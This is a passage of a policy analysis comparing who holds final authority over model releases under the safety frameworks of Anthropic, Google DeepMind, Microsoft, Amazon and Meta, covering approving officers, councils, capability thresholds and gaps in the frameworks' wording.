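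Section 4 makes the RSO responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions based on Anthropic's risk assessments. This duty isn't tied to the publication of a report, so it fits the release on 10 March better. It mentions only the RSO, so read literally, the policy requires the RSO's approval for a release between reports, but not the chief executive's. In practice both would probably have to agree, because Anthropic is very unlikely to release an important model against its chief executive's wishes. But the policy explicitly requires a joint decision only for Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them. It is also unclear which deployment decisions are "relevant", and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the word.

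Anthropic partly fills the gap with what it calls off-cycle updates. It must publish an analysis of a new model's risks when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document. For a model that Anthropic uses only internally, the rule applies if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish after determining that the model meets this condition.

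The comparison with models that Anthropic has already analysed closes a potential loophole. If Anthropic could compare each model only with the one before it, it could release a series of slightly better models and never have to publish anything. Under the rule, the small improvements add up until a model is significantly better than the last one Anthropic analysed.

Still, this rule covers publishing an analysis and doesn't require anyone's permission for a release. Anthropic doesn't specify who approves an off-cycle analysis, whether other staff must comment on it or whether it has to go to the board. It also doesn't specify who determines that a model is "significantly" more capable. That judgement may come late. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had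 not always noticed immediately when its model development sped up significantly, and might not notice in time in the future. For internal models, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes this judgement, so a late judgement also delays the analysis.

The safeguards could also change between reports. Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards described in its last Risk Report or to track and report any noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic could therefore release a model with weaker safeguards, and the public might not hear about the change for months. Anthropic must also explain in the next report how it made certain decisions on internal use, but it makes no such promise for public releases.

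### What changed in February 2026

The same two officers already made the final decision under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic used from October 2024 until February 2026, but they decided different things and at different times.

In the older versions, staff wrote a Capability Report after testing a model thoroughly. If they thought the model was still well below a threshold, they had to make the case for this in the report and recommend what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the RSO then made the "ultimate determination" on whether the case was good enough and decided any questions about deployment, according to a passage of version 2.0 quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. If the model needed stronger protections, the two officers used a Safeguards Report to decide whether those protections were sufficient.

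In version 2.2, Anthropic could treat a model as acceptable if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. The officers still needed to use judgement, especially on what counted as "far enough", but the policy set the question they had to answer and what had to follow from the answer.

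The older versions didn't require a full assessment for every release either. Anthropic had to do one when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or had accumulated six months of improvements made after the initial training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently on twice as much computing power would reach the limit. Anthropic could release a modest update without a new report, and still can. But Risk Reports are now due on a schedule, and a large jump in capability leads only to an off-cycle analysis rather than a full assessment.

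Version 3.0 replaced the two kinds of report with Risk Reports that cover all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. The officers now approve a broader judgement about whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it should go ahead. This suits risks that don't depend on a single model, such as the risk that several models together speed up AI research. It also gives the officers more discretion, which they have to exercise jointly less often than the pace of releases might suggest.

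The officers no longer have an explicit duty to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic must discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, so the officers approve that conclusion when they approve the report. But Anthropic also announces such conclusions elsewhere. In November 2026, it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated research. The policy says only that a model is "highly capable" if "we conclude" that it has crossed the threshold, without specifying who reaches that conclusion when it is announced outside a Risk Report.

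### The separate compliance framework

It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 also gives the final decision to the chief executive and the RSO. The joint approval in the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically apply, because the law may cover a risk that Anthropic's Risk Reports don't have to address. The two may well decide in such a case too, but the policy doesn't require it.

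### Who decided in practice?

Anthropic's announcements, like OpenAI's, tend to use "we" and "our". When Anthropic reported its February 2026 finding on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the finding "our determination" and did not say who made it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which was still in effect, the chief executive and the RSO should have made this determination, but readers have to work that out themselves.

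The same version was in force in late May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are stronger safeguards against the theft of its models and their misuse for chemical or biological weapons. That decision should again have been up to the two officers. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic named the officers in its report on the activation, in its 2026 Risk Reports or in the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

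Outsiders may never learn whether the two officers gave the approvals the policy requires. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could ask for evidence that both officers approved each Risk Report. However, Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the review, and the reviewer doesn't assess whether the decisions were good.

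Amodei has publicly announced some of Anthropic's largest recent decisions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, describes the essay in which he announced the November 2026 pause in general releases and the training delay. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to work on safety, security and alignment. The report doesn't mention the RSO.

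If Amodei and the RSO both have to approve a release, either can prevent one, so Amodei could have ordered the pause alone without bypassing the RSO or breaking the policy. A decision to resume general releases would be more revealing, because the RSO would have to agree to it.

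## Who decides at Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind doesn't say which part of the company makes the decision. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. This function could be a committee, a department or a single official. The glossary added in this version doesn't include the term.

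The company has been more specific elsewhere. In February 2025 it listed three councils that might approve its plans for a risky model, and in February 2026 Google wrote that a "Launch Review forum" approves model releases. It is hard to tell how these bodies relate to one another or to the governance function.

### From an alert to an approval

Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, to the Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against both sets of levels before its first release outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

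Each Critical Capability Level also has a slightly lower alert threshold. Crossing it means that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. If a new model crosses the alert threshold for cyberattacks, for example, Google DeepMind estimates how close the model is to the critical level and analyses the risk, with help from outside experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards such as monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

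If the model has reached the critical level, Google DeepMind tests the safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and must support that assessment with a safety case. A model that has reached only a tracked level needs the assessment but not the safety case. The governance function then reviews the material and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If monitoring after the release leads to a material change in the safety case, the function reviews it again.

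The function has to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It can consider how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether a competitor's public model is just as capable but less well protected. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

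For misuse risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, this approval is required only for releases outside the company. For risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models, it is also required for "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate research or to build Google's own security systems.

Google DeepMind doesn't clearly assign several earlier judgements to the function. It says "we" determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and a model that has reached none "will be deemed" acceptable. Whoever makes that finding can therefore clear a model without the function reviewing it. Google DeepMind also uses "we" for whoever decides whether the model is secure enough against theft. It recommends a security level for each critical level, but can accept a lower one if, for example, other developers protect similar models no better.

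If the function decides that the residual risk of a release to a few trusted testers is acceptable, Google DeepMind can skip the capability assessment it would otherwise do first.

### How the councils came and went

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) named no approving body. The company wrote that "we" would formulate a response plan, and that it was exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met an evaluation threshold. Those bodies may have been outside Google, since the phrase comes from a passage on involving external authorities and experts.

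The councils appear only in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Once a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve the response plan. Google DeepMind gave three examples: its own AGI Safety Council, its own Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

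| Version | Approves the response plan | Approves the release of a model at a critical level | Councils named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "the appropriate corporate governance body" | All three, as examples |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Not specified | "the appropriate governance function" | None |
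| 3.1 (April 2026) | Not specified | "the appropriate governance function" | None |

Even in version 2.0, Google DeepMind didn't commit to particular councils. It introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so one council might have been enough, and an unlisted body might have qualified. The list applied to response plans, but for the later decision on whether a safety case was good enough for general release, Google DeepMind referred only to "the appropriate corporate governance body". That body could stop a general release, because Google DeepMind (2025) said when announcing version 2.0 that one would happen only if the body approved the safety case.

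Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the councils and replaced the "corporate governance body" with a more vaguely described "governance function". Version 2.0 had required approval only for general release, but version 3.0 required it for every external release of a model at a critical level and for large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 changed "large scale" to "high-risk" and extended the requirement to models that have reached only a tracked level.

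Version 3.1 no longer requires a governance body to approve response plans. Under version 2.0, adjusting an alert threshold as part of a response plan would have needed that approval. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind's staff may be able to make the change without anyone else's consent. The company may still send these plans to the councils, but it no longer commits to doing so.

### Do the councils advise or approve?

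Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Google DeepMind (2025) added in December that the council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments.

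Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. In April 2025, two months after listing the council among the possible approvers, Google DeepMind (2025) described it as a group that analyses risks and recommends safety measures. Version 2.0 of the framework also made the council responsible for periodically reviewing how the company implemented it.

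These descriptions mostly suggest that the councils are advisers, and such descriptions predate version 2.0. In slides from September 2024, Belias (2024), then Google DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, presented the Responsibility and Safety Council as an advisory and review group. The best reading of version 2.0 is probably that the councils usually advised but could also approve a response plan when a model set off an alert. Since September 2025, the framework has not explicitly given either council that power.

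The Google Trust & Compliance Council's chair, members and exact remit are unconfirmed. Its name suggests that it works across Google rather than within Google DeepMind, which would give people outside the lab a say in the decision. The only confirmed members of the other two councils are their leaders, who are all Google DeepMind executives. As far as anyone outside can tell, an approval by either of those councils would therefore be a decision by the lab's own management.

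### The Launch Review forum

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its February account of its responsible AI work, is more direct than version 3.1. Google wrote that its model launches go to "Google DeepMind’s Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors and makes recommendations on longer-term questions. Its description of these forums doesn't mention the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council.

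The forum could be the "appropriate governance function" for releases, so that the same group judges the residual risk and approves the launch. Or another body could judge the risk first, and the forum could then decide whether the model is ready to launch. The forum is unlikely to be the only governance function, since the function also reviews some internal uses, which aren't releases. "Appropriate" may mean that different bodies handle different cases. Google didn't mention the forum in version 3.1, published two months after the report, so that version doesn't explain how the two are connected.

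Suppose a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, and the AGI Safety Council thinks the safety case is too weak while the Launch Review forum finds it convincing. If the council is the appropriate function, Google can't release the model under its own rules. If the forum is, it can disregard the council's advice. Whoever chooses the appropriate function would in effect decide whether to release the model, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify who that is.

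### Who has the last word?

None of the four versions gives the final decision to the chief executive of Google DeepMind or of Google. They also don't explain how a council reaches a decision, for example by voting, by seeking consensus or by leaving it to the chair. OpenAI, by contrast, specifies that the Chair of its Safety Advisory Group settles the group's position, and that the chief executive can then reject it.

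Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance, in which Google DeepMind states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures". This implies that an unresolved disagreement goes to someone more senior, but Google DeepMind doesn't identify that person or explain when a disagreement must be escalated.

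The company's reporting lines suggest that the final decision could rest with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026 as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. Demis Hassabis had given up the title of chief executive to become chairman (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Pichai could presumably settle a dispute between Kavukcuoglu's staff and a Google-wide council, but this is an inference from how companies usually work. Google neither commits to bringing such disputes to him nor rules out that he could overturn a refusal.

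Such a dispute is plausible. Axios reported at the time of the change that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. If a council asked for another month of safety work in those circumstances, it would need to know whether its refusal to approve the release was binding.

### Is the governance section too thin?

A GovAI staff member, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section "thin". The author objects that Google DeepMind doesn't assign particular decisions to anyone or explain how concerns reach senior staff, who could stop a release or how it settles disputes between teams. The author still considers version 3.1 an improvement overall, mainly because of its tracked levels and stronger security standard, but thinks it relies on internal judgement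 with little accountability to outsiders.

The criticism seems right. Anyone checking whether Google DeepMind followed its own rule needs to know whose approval the rule requires. Otherwise, a company could ask a different committee each time, or create a new one for a difficult case, and still claim that the "appropriate" function had approved the release.

Google DeepMind could reply that a large company reorganises often and shouldn't have to rewrite its safety framework each time. The change of leadership in August 2026 supports this. If version 3.1 had given the final decision to Google DeepMind's chief executive, it would have been unclear four months later who held that power, because Kavukcuoglu took over with a different title. A standing council can continue when its chair leaves. It can also bring together people who understand weapons, security and the law, though having a council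 decide may make it harder to hold any one person responsible.

But this is a reason to name a council instead of a person, as version 2.0 partly did. Version 3.1 names neither. Google DeepMind could keep most of its flexibility by naming the body that normally decides and promising to announce any change.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have written a separate compliance document. This helps readers, who don't have to compare two accounts of who decides, but it also leaves them without a second document to fill the gaps in the first.

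### Who approved the Gemini models?

Google's release records could show which body it considers appropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had carried out "assurance evaluations" before the release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". A week after first making that statement, Google still hadn't published a card. The statement didn't identify who looked at the test results and approved the release.

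It is unconfirmed whether Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) or its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) identifies an approving body. In its *Progress Report*, Google says the Gemini 3 Pro report explains "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The "we" could be the Launch Review forum, since Google wrote three months later that the forum approves model releases, but Google doesn't make that connection.

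Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, when the latest confirmed version of its framework was 3.1. It published far more about this model. The model card has 14 pages and the safety report 217, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. It is unconfirmed whether Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) names the body that approved the release. Kavukcuoglu signed the launch announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), but signing a blog post doesn't necessarily mean they approved the model.

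thezvi points out that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. Under version 3.1, the governance function reviews a model that has reached a threshold, and a model that has reached none doesn't need its approval. Google DeepMind doesn't specify who decides how to treat a model when the evidence is unclear. The cautious choice would be to treat it as having reached the threshold and send it to the function. thezvi also quotes Google's statement that the results of its adversarial tests "satisfied required launch thresholds", and isn't reassured by it. Somebody must have set those requirements, and it could have been the Launch Review forum, the governance function or the team running the tests.

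Google also released Argon in stages. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that trusted cybersecurity specialists got access first, with paying developers and subscribers next and a wider release to follow. Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, but a voluntary process doesn't give the government a formal veto.

Each stage probably needed its own approval. The function has to judge the risk of the "proposed" release, and the size of the release affects that risk. Safeguards that are good enough for a few hundred vetted specialists may be too weak for millions of subscribers. But Google DeepMind doesn't explicitly require a new decision each time it widens access, so the function could have approved the whole sequence at the start.

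## Who decides at Microsoft and Amazon?

At Microsoft, "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to release a potentially dangerous model. At Amazon, "senior leadership" takes part in a go/no-go decision and must approve the safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold. Neither company mentions its chief executive in this process or clearly identifies who has to agree.

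The latest confirmed version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with OpenAI's compliance document, dates from February 2026. It changes much of the process leading to a decision but keeps the February 2025 version's wording on who makes it. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) dates from February 2025, and Amazon was still citing it in January 2026.

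California has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Microsoft revised its framework to fit new laws in California, New York and the EU. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon relies on its 2025 text or has written a separate compliance document.

### How a Microsoft model gets its rating

Microsoft first screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment. This tests general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, that tend to come before dangerous ones. Microsoft runs it at several points in training, again before deployment, and at least every six months.

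Microsoft now screens every model that falls under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Under the first version of its framework, it screened models that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The change gives Microsoft's staff less say over which models to screen.

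But they have more say over what happens next. A model gets a deeper assessment if it demonstrates "frontier capabilities". In 2025 Microsoft defined this as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general ability, or better performance than those models in most general abilities. The 2026 version doesn't define the term, and Microsoft doesn't specify who decides whether a model qualifies.

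In the deeper assessment, testers try to draw out dangerous abilities, for instance by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools. They may also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Microsoft doesn't require whoever rates the model to be independent of that team.

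The model gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. The line between medium and high matters most because a model rated high needs further review and stronger safeguards before release. For weapons, a model rates medium if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. It rates high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one.

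These definitions don't cover a model that greatly helps an expert with a known threat. Such a model provides more than "some assistance" but doesn't fit either description of high risk, so someone has to choose its rating.

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities in 2026, but hasn't yet defined risk levels for them. It says it is still researching how to test for these risks and how much risk to accept.

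### What the Executive Officers approve

After adding safeguards to a model rated high or critical, Microsoft tests it again. The Executive Officers receive the assessments from before and after, along with a recommendation to deploy the model. The recommendation has to argue that:

- the safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium;
- the benefits outweigh the residual risk;
- the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

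The officers make the final decision on whether to approve this recommendation. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks. An officer could therefore object to careless testing even if the results looked reassuring.

Microsoft doesn't explicitly allow the officers to release a model whose risk is still high. OpenAI's Leadership, by contrast, can accept "any residual risks". A Microsoft officer who wanted to release such a model would first need a lower rating for it, so the staff who assign the ratings might come under pressure. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the officers can change a rating themselves.

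It is also unclear whether the officers must approve models that were rated low or medium from the start. The passage on their decision makes no exception for these models. But elsewhere Microsoft allows them to be deployed under its ordinary responsible AI programme, and a model that needed no extra safeguards may have no second assessment to send to the officers. If the officers see only models with higher ratings, whoever assigns the first rating can determine whether they see a model.

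### Which officers, and which delegates?

Microsoft capitalises "Executive Officers" but doesn't define the term or say who it covers. The chief executive could be one of them. The only officer identified by a specific title is the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to the company's practices under the framework before Microsoft adopts them. That officer may well take part in release decisions too, as an Executive Officer or a delegate, but Microsoft doesn't commit to that.

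The plural "officers" suggests that at least two decide together, but it could also describe a group whose members can each act alone. Microsoft sets no minimum number of approvals and has no rule for resolving disagreements.

The reference to officers in the plural is even less of a safeguard because they can delegate the decision. Two officers could both delegate to the same vice president, who could then approve a release alone. Microsoft doesn't require delegates to have a particular rank or exclude people from the team that built the model. Delegates can also take over the officers' duty to check whether staff acted in good faith, so a delegate from that team could be vouching for their own colleagues.

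A good reason to allow delegation is that senior executives at a company as large as Microsoft have little time for any single model, and a specialist may understand the evidence better than an executive who reads only a summary. Microsoft could keep this advantage while choosing delegates from outside the development team, as it already does with the experts who decide whether to involve outside evaluators.

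Microsoft's framework specifies no way for an officer to stop a release they think is dangerous once a colleague has approved it. Employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish, and the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. But Microsoft doesn't promise to delay a release while it investigates a concern.

### What happens when an Amazon model crosses a threshold?

Amazon sets one threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, rather than rating models on a scale. A model crosses the weapons threshold, for example, if its guidance could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what public research and tools already allow. Amazon tests its frontier models during training, before deployment, and before major updates that could make them meaningfully more capable.

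If an evaluation result exceeds a threshold, the team that ran the evaluation reports to senior leadership. The report goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will measure whether they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. Finally, it reviews the safeguard test results "as part of a go/no-go decision".

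Amazon says explicitly that leadership must approve the safeguards, but is less clear about who makes the go/no-go decision. Leadership probably makes it, though the wording would also allow someone else to decide after hearing leadership's views. Whoever decides is bound by Amazon's promise not to deploy a model if its safeguards can't "appropriately mitigate" the risks, though someone still has to judge what is appropriate.

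It is also unclear whether "senior leadership" means the three recipients of the report or a larger group. The recipients' interests may well differ. The senior vice president's team built the model and may be eager to launch it, while the Chief Security Officer has more reason to worry about misuse. The lawyer may only advise.

Amazon's senior vice president might find the safeguards for a new model convincing while the Chief Security Officer thinks that hackers could easily get around them. The launch has to wait if both must approve, but the senior vice president can go ahead if either can approve for "senior leadership". Amazon has no rule for settling such a dispute and doesn't require anyone to take it to the chief executive.

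Amazon doesn't mention delegation either. It may not need to, since "senior leadership" is vague enough to cover many executives. If Amazon wanted someone else to approve the safeguards, it could ask another senior leader.

If no evaluation exceeds a threshold, Amazon requires only that someone review the results "during launch processes". When the results are mixed, the testers' interpretation may determine whether senior leadership hears about the model.

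### Models that other companies built

Both companies also offer their cloud customers models from other developers. Amazon's framework covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but discusses the framework only in connection with its own Nova models.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to offer a new model through Amazon's cloud. Someone at Amazon also has to agree to host it, but Amazon's framework doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

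Amazon still considers the risks. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), discusses an Anthropic model that passes any request that triggers its guardrails to the older Claude Opus 4.8. She argues that the newer model offers much stronger reasoning without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities. It is unconfirmed whether she approved the model or only explained the decision.

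Microsoft screens models built by other companies if it has fine-tuned them with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the fine-tuning would have to use more than 10²⁵. The Executive Officers would presumably decide whether to release such a model, because Microsoft doesn't describe a separate process.

If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used, it assumes a total of 10²⁵ operations. This is cautious for the very largest models, because if the true figure were 10²⁶, Microsoft would have to screen the model after a tenth of the fine-tuning that would trigger screening under the usual rule.

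The rule doesn't apply to models that Microsoft hosts unchanged or fine-tunes only lightly. This makes sense if the aim is to catch large gains in ability, but light fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Microsoft's broader governance programme for all the models it develops and deploys may cover these cases, but the framework doesn't identify who makes the release decisions under it.

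Microsoft once described a more formal arrangement for OpenAI's models. According to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board reviewed frontier models before release. Microsoft doesn't mention the board in its 2026 framework, and whether the board still exists is unconfirmed.

### Who approved the Nova models?

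Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, who work on responsible AI for Nova at Amazon, declare Nova 2.0 Lite "safe for public release" in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), but they don't identify anyone who approved the release. Their report is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks after the model's service card (AWS, 2025), so the model was already out.

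Amazon didn't necessarily break its rules by leaving senior leadership out of the report. Krishna and colleagues write that the model hadn't crossed any threshold, so the framework didn't require leadership to approve the model's safeguards. But it matters who reached that conclusion, because some of the evidence was open to interpretation.

On a test of virology lab troubleshooting, for instance, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, while expert virologists average 22.1%. This score doesn't show that the model could guide a novice all the way to a working weapon, which the threshold requires. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and also concluded that the model was below the weapons threshold overall, but found that it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks.

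Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Someone had to decide that a meaningful improvement in one of the four weapons fields didn't cross the threshold. If they had decided that it did, senior leadership would have had to approve the new safeguards before deployment.

The report also defines the cyber threshold inconsistently. Under Amazon's framework, a model crosses it by enabling a *moderately skilled* person to find and exploit valuable new security flaws. Krishna and colleagues at one point define it as enabling a *non-expert* to do so. That is harder, so a more capable model could still fall below the threshold. They refer to moderately skilled people again in their conclusion, so this may just be careless wording. But Amazon doesn't specify who would decide if the two definitions gave different answers.

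Krishna and colleagues also write that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release. In the same report, METR states only that the model doesn't cross the threshold for automated AI research, and that METR relied mainly on results from Amazon. The report doesn't name an outside reviewer for cyberattacks. The reviewers' findings are useful evidence, but METR's statement isn't an approval of the release as a whole.

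Amazon published a similar report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, on an earlier model. We have not confirmed whether the report identifies who approved the release.

### Who approved Microsoft's MAI models?

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not name an approver, give a risk rating or mention the Frontier Governance Framework. It directs readers to the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for details of the safety evaluations. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, writes there that it looked for vulnerabilities throughout development and fixed them before release. It is unconfirmed whether the report gives a risk rating or says who approved the model.

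The Executive Officers may not have had to approve MAI-Thinking-1. The model has about 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft AI trained it on about 33.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before reinforcement learning. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. Reinforcement learning could have taken MAI-Thinking-1 past the EU threshold, but probably not California's. If the model fell below both and no other legal trigger applied, Microsoft's framework wouldn't have required even the initial screening.

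Microsoft also released the model in stages. The model card describes a private preview that customers could request to join, and by 12 August 2026 the model was in public preview, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Microsoft's framework doesn't define "deployment", so even if a model needs the officers' approval, it is unclear whether they must approve it before a private preview, or again when more people get access.

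Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), for an image generator, lists Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited as the developer. As with the companies named in OpenAI's compliance document, the developer's name doesn't show who approved the release.

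## Who decides at Meta and xAI?

Meta's Chief AI Officer must approve the release of any model covered by the company's safety framework. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, requires someone to judge a model's risks acceptable before release, but the four confirmed versions of its framework don't specify who.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaces the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. xAI (2026) put the latest confirmed version of its framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, into effect on 30 June.

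### From threat modelling to residual risk at Meta

Meta's staff first compare a planned model with similar ones from Meta and other developers. They also hold workshops with experts to identify threat scenarios, Meta's term for the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. In one, a small group with little scientific skill uses AI to complete the complicated work of developing a chemical or biological weapon.

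Testers then examine the model, typically without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to give it one of three ratings:

- moderate or lower, if it couldn't substantially contribute to any threat scenario;
- high, if releasing it could substantially contribute to one;
- critical, if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned deployment.

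To "substantially contribute" is to be a material factor in the outcome, which leaves the two officers a lot of room for judgement. In cybersecurity, a fixed rule removes some of that room. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it as planned until testing it on more realistic attacks.

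This rule is fairly cautious. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would trigger it, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the residual risk, usually by asking how much the model could still contribute to each threat scenario. The research or product teams involved review this assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed", before the decision on whether to release the model.

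### One officer or two?

Meta describes the release decision in two sections that don't quite match. Under section 2.1.3, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve the model, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. Under section 2.3, the Director carries out the process, but the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment.

Meta probably means that either officer can send a model back for more work but only the Chief AI Officer can approve it, which would make the two passages consistent. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and must give the Director enough staff, money and computing power.

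If the Director wants another month of testing but the Chief AI Officer thinks the model is ready, the Chief AI Officer can probably approve it anyway. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a stronger position than the Director, because that officer probably has a veto.

The Director has more formal power over the initial rating, which the two officers assign together. Meta doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. A Director who insisted on a high rating could in theory force Meta to add safeguards, but would have to oppose their own boss to do so.

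Meta allows release only after safeguards have brought a model's residual risk down to moderate or lower, so its Chief AI Officer can't knowingly approve a model whose residual risk is still high. Microsoft's officers face a similar limit. But Meta's Chief AI Officer also oversees the whole testing and mitigation process, so the limit works only if the people who assess the residual risk are willing to report that it is still high.

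Fortune (2026) identified Alexandr Wang as the Chief AI Officer in April. The Director's name is unconfirmed. Meta doesn't say who appoints either officer, and it gives its chief executive no explicit role in the decision.

Other people at Meta might still be able to delay a release. New launches across the company go through a mandatory risk review, which checks that the safeguards are in place. Meta doesn't say who conducts this review or whether they could stop a model the Chief AI Officer had approved. An internal governance team periodically examines how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance.

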